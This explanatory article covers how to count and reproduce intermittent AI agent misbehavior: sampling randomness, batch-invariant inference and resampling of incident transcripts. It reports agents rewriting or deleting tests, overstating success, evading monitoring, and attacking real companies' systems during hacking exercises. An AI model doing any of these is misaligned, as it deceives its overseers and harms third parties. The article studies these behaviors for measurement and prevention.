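# Reproducing and Measuring Intermittent Misbehavior in AI Agents

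## What an intermittent failure is and how it is counted

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. It works through a task in many small steps. An agent given the same task a hundred times will not do the same thing each time. Most of the attempts may be honest and competent, while in a few the agent deletes a test it could not pass or reports work it never did. Misbehavior is intermittent when it occurs in some attempts at a task but not in others.

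Intermittent misbehavior is common in current systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises in which they must find a secret string of characters in a simulated environment, under rules about what they may do. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time. For instance, some searched the internet for a solution, and some probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer.

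Saying that an agent misbehaves "some of the time" is a claim about probability. A figure such as "cheats 2% of the time" means little unless it is clear what the 2% is a percentage of.

### How one task leads to many different runs

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the company's Claude models as generating text this way. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, but outputs can still differ because the load on the server slightly changes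 the arithmetic.

An agent repeats this in a loop. Some of the tokens it produces form a tool call, such as a command to run the tests. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. One early draw can therefore change the rest of the attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, warns that mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns.

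Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program until a test passes. In 60% of attempts, its first idea works. In the other 40%, the test still fails, and from that point the agent has a 25% chance of cheating by rewriting the test. It therefore cheats in 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% of all attempts, although it had no 10% chance of cheating at any single step. In general, the probability of one exact sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of all the random draws in it, including any tool results that vary. The probability of misbehavior is the sum of the probabilities of every sequence that contains misbehavior. A real agent has far too many possible sequences for anyone to calculate that sum, so people run the agent on the task repeatedly and count the attempts in which it misbehaves.

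A *scenario* is a fixed task, with its instructions, tools and environment, that an agent can attempt many times. A *run* is one complete attempt at a scenario, from the first input to the last action. Anthropic uses "task" and "trial" for much the same things. *Intermittent misbehavior* is misbehavior whose probability of occurring in a run of a given scenario is strictly between 0 and 1. A *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether a run contained the misbehavior. The *per-run rate* is the probability that a single run of a stated scenario, or of one drawn from a stated set, contains the misbehavior.

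If a grader finds misbehavior in x of K runs of a scenario, the natural estimate of the per-run rate is x/K. Both x and K depend on choices, and x depends on what the grader examines. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends by telling a customer "Your flight has been booked", but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the closing message would miss a false report. AISI used a language model to read each run's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that grader may have missed some attempts.

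K depends on which attempts count as runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes running every task five times under an identical configuration, because "one run is a sample". It first excludes attempts in which the infrastructure failed, for example because the sandbox (the sealed-off computer in which the agent works) stopped working. This can noticeably change the rate. If the infrastructure failed in 20 of 100 attempts and the agent cheated in 4 of the rest, its rate is 4/80, or 5%, rather than 4%.

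### One scenario, a set of scenarios, a deployment

People often quote a single failure rate for an agent without saying whether it is the rate in one scenario, the average over a set of scenarios, or the rate needed to predict how many failures a whole deployment will produce.

Most published figures are averages over a set of scenarios. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the mean share of runs with cheating across the 25 scenarios, which is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

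An average of 8.0% could come from an agent that cheats in 8% of the runs of every scenario, or from one that cheats in every run of two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. The second agent would not be intermittent in any scenario. Similarly, a 20% rate in one scenario and zero in the other 24 gives an average of 0.8%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone also cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Their remedy is to run each task several times and compute a separate rate for each.

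Real agents seem to fall somewhere between these extremes. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one mid-range model, GLM-5.1, through 32 test points five times. The model's overall quality score barely changed between runs, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet only 15 points passed all five times, while one failed all five times and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. These were failures to complete the work, not misbehavior, but the same arithmetic applies. Even the 15 points that always passed may not all be reliable, because a scenario with a 10% failure rate will still pass five times in a row 59% of the time (0.9^5).

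For a deployment, the mix of work matters as well. If the agent will do N runs, and scenario i makes up a share w_i of them and has rate p_i, then

expected failures = N × (w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + …).

A test set usually gives every scenario the same weight, even though some scenarios come up more often in real use. Suppose the 0.8% average comes from a single scenario with a 20% failure rate. Applying the average to a million runs predicts 8,000 failures. But the expected number is 200 if the bad scenario makes up one run in a thousand, and 20,000 if it makes up one in ten.

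Records of actual use avoid this problem because each kind of session appears in them as often as it does in the sampled traffic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in around 2% of sessions. That is about 170 sessions for each behavior, and at the same rate a million similar sessions would contain about 20,000. These records don't show whether the misbehavior was intermittent, because each session happened once and nobody knows what the agent would have done if the same session had started over.

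### Changed inputs and hidden conditions

Two other things can look like intermittent failure. The input may have changed between attempts, perhaps only by a paraphrase or a different tool result. Or something the tester didn't deliberately vary or record may have changed and triggered the failure.

A small change in input can greatly change how often an agent misbehaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which code could pass only by breaking the instructions. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. (The groups were not perfectly matched, since the 30 worked alone and the 4 belonged to teams whose shared record was still empty.) By the definitions above, these are two scenarios,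 and cheating is intermittent in both, at about 44% and 6%. Pooling the 136 runs would give a rate of 25%, which is wrong for both scenarios.

Careful studies test repeated runs of the same task separately from runs in which something is varied. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times without deliberately changing anything. In separate tests, they used five paraphrases of each instruction, changed tool formats, and simulated tool faults. Models coped fairly well with the faults and new formats, but some were considerably more sensitive to paraphrasing than others.

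Failures caused by ambiguous instructions are harder to classify. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, treats ambiguity as a possible source of differences between repeated runs, alongside randomness and variation in the agent's plans. These failures are still intermittent, because the instruction is the same in every run and token sampling determines which reading the agent follows, but the fix may be to rewrite the instruction.

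Hidden conditions are harder to deal with because nobody is looking at them. In August 2025, an error at Anthropic sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a different configuration. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users could not see which server had answered. Two other bugs overlapped with this one, and the company wrote that the combined reports "looked like random, inconsistent degradation". These bugs affected the quality of responses, but a condition that triggers cheating could go unnoticed in the same way.

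In a team of agents, the hidden condition can be something another agent wrote. Vaid also let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. Only 4% cheated when the record held only honest work, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. If one run in ten happened to include an accepted cheat, a tester who never saved the record would measure a cheating rate of 0.1 × 94% + 0.9 × 4% = 13% and might well attribute the cheating to chance.

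### Ten cheating runs out of a hundred

Suppose an agent cheats in 10 of 100 runs of what the tester believes is the same scenario. One explanation is random failure, where every run had a 10% chance of cheating. Another is triggered failure, where some unlogged detail, such as a leftover file in the agent's working directory, always causes cheating and was present in exactly those 10 runs.

The tester cannot tell from the count which of the two explanations is right. If the failure is random, the number of cheating runs in 100 follows a binomial distribution with a probability of 0.1, and the chance of getting exactly 10 is about 13%. If the agent instead cheats exactly when the leftover file is present, and the file appears in each run independently with a probability of 0.1, the number of cheating runs follows the same distribution. Any given count is therefore as likely under one explanation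 as under the other. Another 1,000 runs would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

Medicine has long had this problem. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, notes that a painkiller that works for everyone 60% of the time gives the same trial result as one that works every time for 60% of people. Researchers who assume the latter may look for a genetic difference that does not exist. Senn describes a trial in which 71 patients received both a lower and a higher dose of the same drug, and eight responded only to the lower one. That is much easier to explain if response varies from one occasion to the next than if it is a fixed trait. Senn advises giving the same person the same treatment more than once.

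For an agent, the equivalent is to restore the full starting state of each of the 100 runs, including files, settings, date and whatever the tools will return, and to run the agent again from there. With ten reruns per starting state, the two explanations predict very different results:

| Reruns from | Random failure | Triggered failure |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 states that led to cheating (100 reruns) | about 10 cheat | all 100 cheat |
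| The 90 states that led to honest runs (900 reruns) | about 90 cheat | none cheat |

A tester can get a fair idea of whether the failure is random with much less effort, by taking one run that ended in cheating and repeating it three times from its restored state. If the failure is random and has a 10% chance of occurring in each run, the probability that the agent will cheat all three times is 0.1^3, or one in a thousand. If the trigger is in the restored state, the agent will cheat every time.

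This test is reliable only if the tester restores the full starting state. Copying the files would not have reproduced Anthropic's problem, because it depended on which server handled the request. If the reruns show cheating at 10% from every starting state, then either the failure is random or the trigger is something the tester did not restore. The tester can then list possible triggers and test each one, such as the leftover file or the server, by assigning it to a random half of the runs and comparing the two halves. A failure can also be partly random and partly triggered. If a detail is present in 20% of runs and leads to cheating in half of those, the overall rate is also 10%. Vaid's figures of 94% and 4% have this mixed form.

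If the failure is random, the 10% rate should carry over to any deployment that resembles the scenario. If a leftover file triggers it, deleting the file will stop the cheating, but the agent will cheat in every run of a deployment where the file is always present. The trigger might even be a cue the agent uses to recognize a test, in which case the measured rate could be very different from the rate in ordinary use.

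### The chance of at least one failure

When failures are random, a per-run rate leads directly to a forecast for many runs. With a rate of p, a single run is clean with a probability of 1 − p. If the runs are independent, k of them are all clean with a probability of (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The assumption that runs are independent can fail because of a hidden condition. Anthropic's misrouted requests were "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. In an extreme case, one server in a hundred always causes the failure and each user stays on one server. The average failure rate is then 1% per run, but a user who does 100 runs has a 99% chance of seeing no failures and a 1% chance of seeing 100.

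If the runs are instead independent, each with the same 1% chance of failure, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

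## Why identical requests produce different outputs

Two runs of a scenario can start from the same text and end differently. Most of this variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. Some comes from rounding errors that vary with server load. Agents add more variation because the tools, websites and people they interact with may respond differently each time.

### Temperature and the random draw

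Before each new token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + …),

where z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. At T = 1, these are the probabilities the model learned in training. Any other temperature has the effect of raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 therefore shrinks small probabilities far more than large ones.

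Suppose a coding agent has just seen a test fail. The next word of its plan could be "fix", "skip" or "delete", with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at T = 1. Other temperatures give:

| Next word | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fix | 100% | 99.0% | 90% | 70.3% |
| skip | 0% | 1.0% | 9% | 22.2% |
| delete | 0% | 0.01% | 1% | 7.4% |

If "delete" leads the agent to delete the test, halving the temperature makes this failure about 80 times rarer, and doubling it makes the failure seven times more common. A failure rate measured at one temperature can therefore be badly wrong at another. Setting the temperature to zero can also make a failure more common. If "delete" had a probability of 40% and the other two words 30% each, the agent would choose "delete" every time at temperature zero.

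Testers often can't choose the temperature for the newest commercial models. Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has rejected requests that set the temperature to anything but the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and it is always on in GPT-6 Astra.

The draw uses a pseudo-random number, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. In effect, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a stretch of 0.90 for "fix", then 0.09 for "skip" and 0.01 for "delete". It generates a number between 0 and 1 and picks the word whose stretch contains that number. The same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers, so if the number for this step is 0.995, the agent will write "delete" every time it runs with that seed, as long as the stretches stay where they are.

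A fixed seed repeats the random draws used to choose tokens, but it doesn't keep the tokens' probabilities the same. If a tiny change in the arithmetic moves the boundary between "skip" and "delete" from 0.9900 to 0.9899, a draw of 0.98995 now gives "delete" instead of "skip". OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* describes outputs with a fixed seed as only "(mostly) deterministic". Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that some variation with the same seed is "not uncommon" and that longer outputs are less repeatable. Longer outputs should vary more because each extra token is another chance for a draw to land near a boundary.

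OpenAI also seems to be abandoning seeds. A user reported on its developer forum (*Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*) that it had marked the seed setting as deprecated in its older Chat Completions interface and left it out of the newer Responses interface. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through Responses, so agents built on it would have no seed to set.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

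The same request often gives different answers even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. The cause begins with how computers add numbers.

Computers keep only a limited number of significant digits, so they round after each addition, and the result can depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real computers use binary digits and keep more of them, but the same thing happens. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) shuffled and added eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different results, although the true sum is always zero.

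This doesn't explain why the order would change between two identical requests. Some programs for graphics processors (GPUs) divide each sum among many cores and add the cores' contributions in whatever order they finish. This is a common explanation, but He points out that a language model's forward pass, the computation that leads from the text to the token scores, usually contains no such step. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. Even a whole server will return identical outputs if it receives an identical set of requests.

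To use the GPU efficiently, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The batch's size varies with traffic, and the set of requests in it is rarely the same twice. Kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, group their additions differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum for one request. In a small batch this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and then combines the partial results. On the three-digit machine, a single core working from left to right would get 1000, while a split that put the two 4s together would get 1010. Other users' requests affect only how the additions are grouped, and no information leaks from one request to another.

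Rounding differences are usually far too small to affect the output. But when the two highest-scoring tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The software then picks the other token, and the model continues from different text.

Engineers call a system *batch-invariant* if a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests are processed with it. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, define this by writing the output y as a function. Slightly simplified, it is

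y = F(x, s; M, D; B),

where x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model, D the deployment (the serving software, the GPUs and so on) and B everything that depends on other traffic. The system is batch-invariant if F(x, s; M, D; B) = F(x, s; M, D; B′) for any two traffic conditions B and B′. An ordinary server is deterministic only in the weaker sense that it gives the same output when B is also the same.

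### Three operations that need fixing

Operations that treat each number separately involve no sums, so batch size generally does not affect them. Thinking Machines Lab identified three operations in the forward pass that do involve sums and rewrote their kernels.

The simplest operation is normalization. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and it regularly divides this list by the square root of the average of its squared values. This requires a sum of squares, which standard kernels may split among cores when the batch is small. The remedy is to compute each sum on one core, whatever the batch size. Some cores then sit idle when there are few requests, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

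In matrix multiplication, every entry of the result is a sum of products. Kernels normally divide the result into rectangular tiles and give each core a tile. With a small batch there may be too few tiles for all the cores, so the kernel splits the sums as well. It may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which can add in a different order. To avoid these changes, Thinking Machines Lab used one configuration for every batch size and reported that this was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's library. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, tested the same kernels on a matrix size from the model Llama-3.1-8B and found a loss of 63%. The batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for cuBLAS.

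Attention, which combines information from all the earlier tokens, is the hardest of the three. Its sums grow with the length of the text, and the server keeps stored results for earlier tokens in a cache and may process a long prompt in several chunks. The order of addition must therefore stay the same however many tokens are already in the cache. To ensure this, Thinking Machines Lab's software writes new tokens into the cache before the sum begins, so old and new tokens always have the same layout.

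A long text still needs several cores. A standard kernel divides the text evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead, which divides the same text into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232. The boundaries then fall in the same places however busy the server is.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

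Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Later differences brought the total to 80 distinct versions. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

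The speed test used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a single GPU. Generating 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the normal software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than with the normal software.

Gond and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran 350 requests one at a time, then again under simulated traffic. The two outputs for a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs differed again almost immediately, because the model was now continuing two different texts.

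Different wording often leads to the same result, though. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school math problems at temperature zero, under three levels of server load:

| Across the three loads | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed | 790 | 484 |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
| Range of accuracy | 93.7–94.0% | 94.6–94.9% |

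Only about 4% of the problems with changed text also had a changed answer. A tester who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed even those changes, because gains on some problems canceled out losses on others.

Misbehavior can therefore be intermittent even at temperature zero, because it can depend on a hidden condition, server load. If an agent's two best plans are nearly tied and rounding errors lead it to choose the dishonest one when the batch is small, a tester with a quiet private server would see more cheating than users of a busy public one. Simultaneous runs would also not be independent, because they share the same traffic.

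### Deterministic engines and hosted services in 2026

An inference engine is the software that runs a model on GPUs and handles requests. Two widely used open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, now have batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests in which SGLang ran prompts 50 times in varying batches. One prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode, but every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode.

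SGLang's mode also works above temperature zero. It adds a random amount to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. It calculates the random amounts from the request's own seed, and they follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token's chance of being picked equals its probability. The same input and seed should then always give the same token, but Xin and colleagues found that a request's output still changed when another request in its batch used temperature zero or top-p, which samples only from the most probable tokens.

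A single setting turns on batch invariance in vLLM, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* includes an example with a fixed seed at temperature 0.7. The feature is still in beta, but the vLLM project has tested it on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

Researchers have since looked for faster methods. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep the fast kernels but always give them batches of the same shape, which CoRun does by padding. This works because most kernels add numbers in the same order when the batch shape is the same. Detent also keeps fast kernels, but it fixes in advance which ones to use, a choice the engine would normally make based on the current batch.

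LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in windows of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the engine discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The engine does this extra work only for requests that need determinism. In SGLang's deterministic mode, by contrast, one such request in a batch of eleven cut the output of the whole batch from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

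The reported costs vary widely:

| Method | Slowdown compared with normal mode |
|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode, one GPU | 34% on average (LMSYS); 39–49% (Xin and colleagues) |
| SGLang's and vLLM's modes, mostly on four GPUs | 1.67 to 10.3 times the latency (Xin and colleagues) |
| Fixed batch shape | 5.4–6.9% (*BlockLock*) |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency (Xin and colleagues) |

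The two measurements on one GPU agree fairly well. The tests on four GPUs used larger models and heavier traffic, and the worst slowdowns came from runs when requests arrived faster than the engine could process them. A slowdown of 30 to 50% is probably acceptable for a tester who runs a small open-weight model without much time pressure.

Even then, outputs are repeatable only on the same setup. Detent, for example, requires the same model, deployment and kernel settings. On one set of the math problems, SGLang's deterministic mode and Detent each produced answers that stayed the same at two levels of load, but one scored 93.63% and the other 94.16% because they add numbers in different orders. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change the responses. The effect is strongest in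 reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of a long chain of thought. To repeat a run later, a tester has to record the hardware and software versions as well as the seed.

Outside testers of closed models have fewer options. Anthropic's migration guide says that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models, and newer ones no longer accept the setting. OpenAI used to return a code called the system fingerprint with each response so that developers could notice server changes that might affect repeatability, but its developer reference now marks this field as deprecated. Outside testers therefore have no reliable way to repeat a run of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra exactly.

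### What agents add

A batch-invariant engine gives the same output for the same input, but after an agent's first step, much of its input comes from outside the model.

One reason identical requests produce different outputs is that tools don't always take the same time to run. Suppose an agent's test suite takes about 60 seconds and the software stops any command after 60 seconds. If the suite finishes in time, the agent receives the passing results, but in a slightly slower run it receives a timeout and may disable the slowest test. Timing matters more with newer interfaces. OpenAI lets GPT-6 keep reasoning and call other tools while it waits for a result, so the same result can arrive before a decision in one run and after it in another. Users can also send GPT-6 new instructions while it works, so a message such as "leave the old files alone" may arrive just before or just after the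 agent deletes them.

The outside world also changes between runs. A web search returns a new page, a software package gets an update, or the last seat on a flight sells out. An earlier run may also have changed something, for example by leaving a file behind or using up a quota. Testers can prevent much of this by running the agent in an isolated copy of the environment and resetting that copy before every run, but the test is then less like real use.

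Some tests include a simulated user, usually a second language model that plays a customer, and its replies are also sampled randomly. The customer might accept the agent's first answer in one run but insist on a refund in another, which puts the agent under more pressure to make something up. Fixing the second model's seed helps only until the agent says something different, because the simulated customer is then replying to a different message. A tester may well want this variation, since real customers also differ, but the measured rate of misbehavior then describes the agent together with that particular simulated user.

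The model behind an agent can change as well. OpenAI told developers in earlier guidance that it might update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. Defaults can also differ between versions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't specify a reasoning effort level now runs at medium, while on Opus 5 it ran at high. A tester who changes only the model's name and sees more cheating can't tell whether the new model or the lower effort is responsible.

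A single run may involve more than one model. When a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Opus 5, developers can have the system automatically send it to another model, such as Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests. If a conversation moves from a Claude Fable model to Opus 5.5, Anthropic's software removes the earlier model's reasoning. The request still succeeds, but the agent continues without the reasoning behind its previous steps. A tester who logs only the final answers of two runs would not know that a different model had finished one of them.

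These differences accumulate over a long run. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of differing from the same step in an earlier run, given that everything before it was identical. A 40-step run then has a 0.95^40, or about 13%, chance of matching the earlier one throughout. Many differences will be harmless, as most were in the math problems. But an agent acts on what it writes, so although two descriptions of a plan may lead to the same command, a different command changes the files that every later step depends on. Agents can also recover from a bad step, for instance when a failed test reveals the mistake, so an early difference does not necessarily change how a run ends.

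### One repeatable run is one draw

If a tester removes all of this variation with a batch-invariant engine, a fixed seed and an environment that resets completely, they can repeat any run exactly. This is very useful for investigating an incident, but repeating a run gives no new information about how often the agent misbehaves.

On a deterministic engine, each seed leads to one particular run, so the tester has to count misbehavior over many different seeds. If an agent cheats in 10% of runs, 100 different seeds will give about 10 runs with cheating, and the tester can repeat any of them by reusing its seed. If the tester instead uses the same seed 100 times, either none of the runs will contain cheating or all of them will. There is a 90% chance that none will, and the tester might then conclude that the agent never cheats. The tester should choose the seeds before seeing any results,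 since anyone choosing afterwards can pick a seed that gives a clean run.

Temperature zero has the same limitation as a fixed seed. On a deterministic setup, the model takes the most probable token at every step, so each scenario has only one outcome. For example, an agent might cheat in 10% of runs at its normal temperature in each of 25 scenarios. If taking the most probable tokens leads to honest behavior in all 25, a tester will see no cheating at temperature zero, however many times they repeat the runs.

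## Reproducing a single incident

When an agent does something harmful, investigators usually have a record of only one run. They want to know exactly what happened, how likely it was and what would have prevented it. Each question needs a different experiment, although people call all three "reproducing the incident".

A *replay* repeats the run token for token. *Resampling* keeps the transcript up to a chosen point, the *prefix*, and has the model continue from there many times. A *reconstruction* rebuilds the scenario and runs the agent again from the first input.

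Suppose an agent deletes a customer database at step 300 of a long run. An exact replay will end in the deletion every time. Resampling from step 299 might lead to the deletion in 60% of continuations, and a reconstruction in only 2% of runs. These figures are compatible, because most new runs never get into the situation the agent faced at step 299. If no run deletes the database earlier than that,

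P(deletion) = P(h_1) × P(deletion | h_1) + P(h_2) × P(deletion | h_2) + …,

where h_1, h_2 and so on are all the transcripts a run could have produced by step 299. Resampling from h_1 estimates P(deletion | h_1) and gives no information about P(h_1). If 3% of runs reach a situation like the recorded one and 60% of those delete the database, this route accounts for 0.03 × 0.60 = 1.8% of runs, and other routes for the remaining 0.2%.

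The experiments also need different records:

| | What to log | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Model version, seed, serving software, hardware, and every input and tool result with its timing | What happened, and what the model computed at each step | How likely it was |
| Resampling | The model's whole context at the chosen point, including its reasoning, plus tool definitions and sampling settings | How likely an outcome was from that point, and which changes to the text alter it | How often runs reach that point |
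| Reconstruction | The starting instructions, files, tools, permissions and time limits, and any faults in the environment | How often the behavior occurs in the rebuilt scenario | Whether the original scenario had the same rate |

An exact replay needs a batch-invariant engine, so outsiders usually can't replay a run of a hosted model. But a developer who has the full text can still feed it through the model and inspect the internal activations, even if the model would not generate the same text again.

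It is easy to log the wrong prefix for resampling. A long run produces more text than a model can take in, so the software periodically replaces older text with a summary that the model writes, a step known as compaction. From then on, the model works from the summary rather than a complete list of its earlier actions. This difference can matter a lot. In one incident in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It almost never said yes just before the second compaction, but did so about 40% of the time just after.

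The log may also lack the model's full reasoning, because companies often give outsiders only a summary of it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had access to the full reasoning when they studied an incident in AISI's own tests in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When they ran the models with summarized reasoning instead, 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue the task. They think the model that writes the summaries produced these refusals. An investigator with only the summaries might conclude that the agent had refused and then attacked anyway.

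### Four incidents in hacking exercises

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models got into third parties' computer systems during hacking exercises, all built by one outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The incidents comprised seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. One run was by Claude Mythos 5 (deployed in June 2026), one by an internal research model, and one by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The other four were by Claude Opus 4.7, and all four attacked the same company.

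Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had often written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic concluded that they attacked for this reason. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. Resampling was one of the methods that led to the change, because it can test whether a stated belief affects what a model does.

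For each test, Anthropic cut a transcript at a chosen action, either edited the preceding text or left it unchanged, and had the model continue. Another model graded whether the continuation contained the action in question. Testing only the next action requires no tools. For longer continuations, a Claude model simulated the tool results, because the recorded results no longer apply once the agent acts differently. Anthropic applied this method to three of the incidents and has not yet studied the Opus 4.6 run in the same depth.

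Anthropic is investigating its own models here, and it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, for a separate investigation. METR gets wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, extendable by agreement. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different document and did not investigate the incidents. Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check its reading of that run.

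### The model that stopped by itself

The internal research model first worked on its assigned target, which shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then searched for the target and reached the public internet. After long deliberation, it decided that the internet it had reached was a replica and began attacking systems near its old target. Hundreds of actions later, it recognized the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

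From the record alone, the model seems to have had a limit that it would not knowingly cross. Anthropic resampled from the point where it recognized the company and let each continuation run for up to ten actions. Only 5.5% of the continuations stopped. The company then edited the evidence or *prefilled* the reasoning, meaning that investigators wrote its opening words and the model carried on from there:

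| Change to the transcript | Continuations that stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details edited to look fake | 0% |
| Prefill stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Neutral prefill | 14% |
| Prefill stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The other two prefills should be compared with the neutral one, because inserting any text may change what the model does next. Telling the model what to conclude still has a very large effect, raising the stopping rate from 14% to 100%. The model reliably stops when its reasoning includes the conclusion that the target is real, but it seldom reaches that conclusion unaided, so the 100% does not show how often it would stop in practice.

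Resampling can also test a remedy. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. From the point where the target shut down, the model gave up within four turns in every continuation. From the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of continuations. This option would probably have prevented the incident, and it works much better before the agent has started looking for other ways to finish.

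### Evidence, permission and reminders

Mythos 5 published malicious software on the internet while describing its surroundings as a simulation. If it acted because it believed this, contrary evidence should have changed its behavior. Anthropic resampled from just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of continuations, with or without the added evidence.

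The model responded to the facts only when an edit made them unambiguous. When a tool result stated that the host was live on the public internet, no continuation went ahead with the original upload, although 22% searched for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed the share of continuations that acted against the target, which fell from 69% to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and nearly all of those continuations only read information without changing anything. A note from the operator cut it to zero. Although the two incidents look similar, a warning about permission would have helped Opus 4.7 much more than a warning that the target was real.

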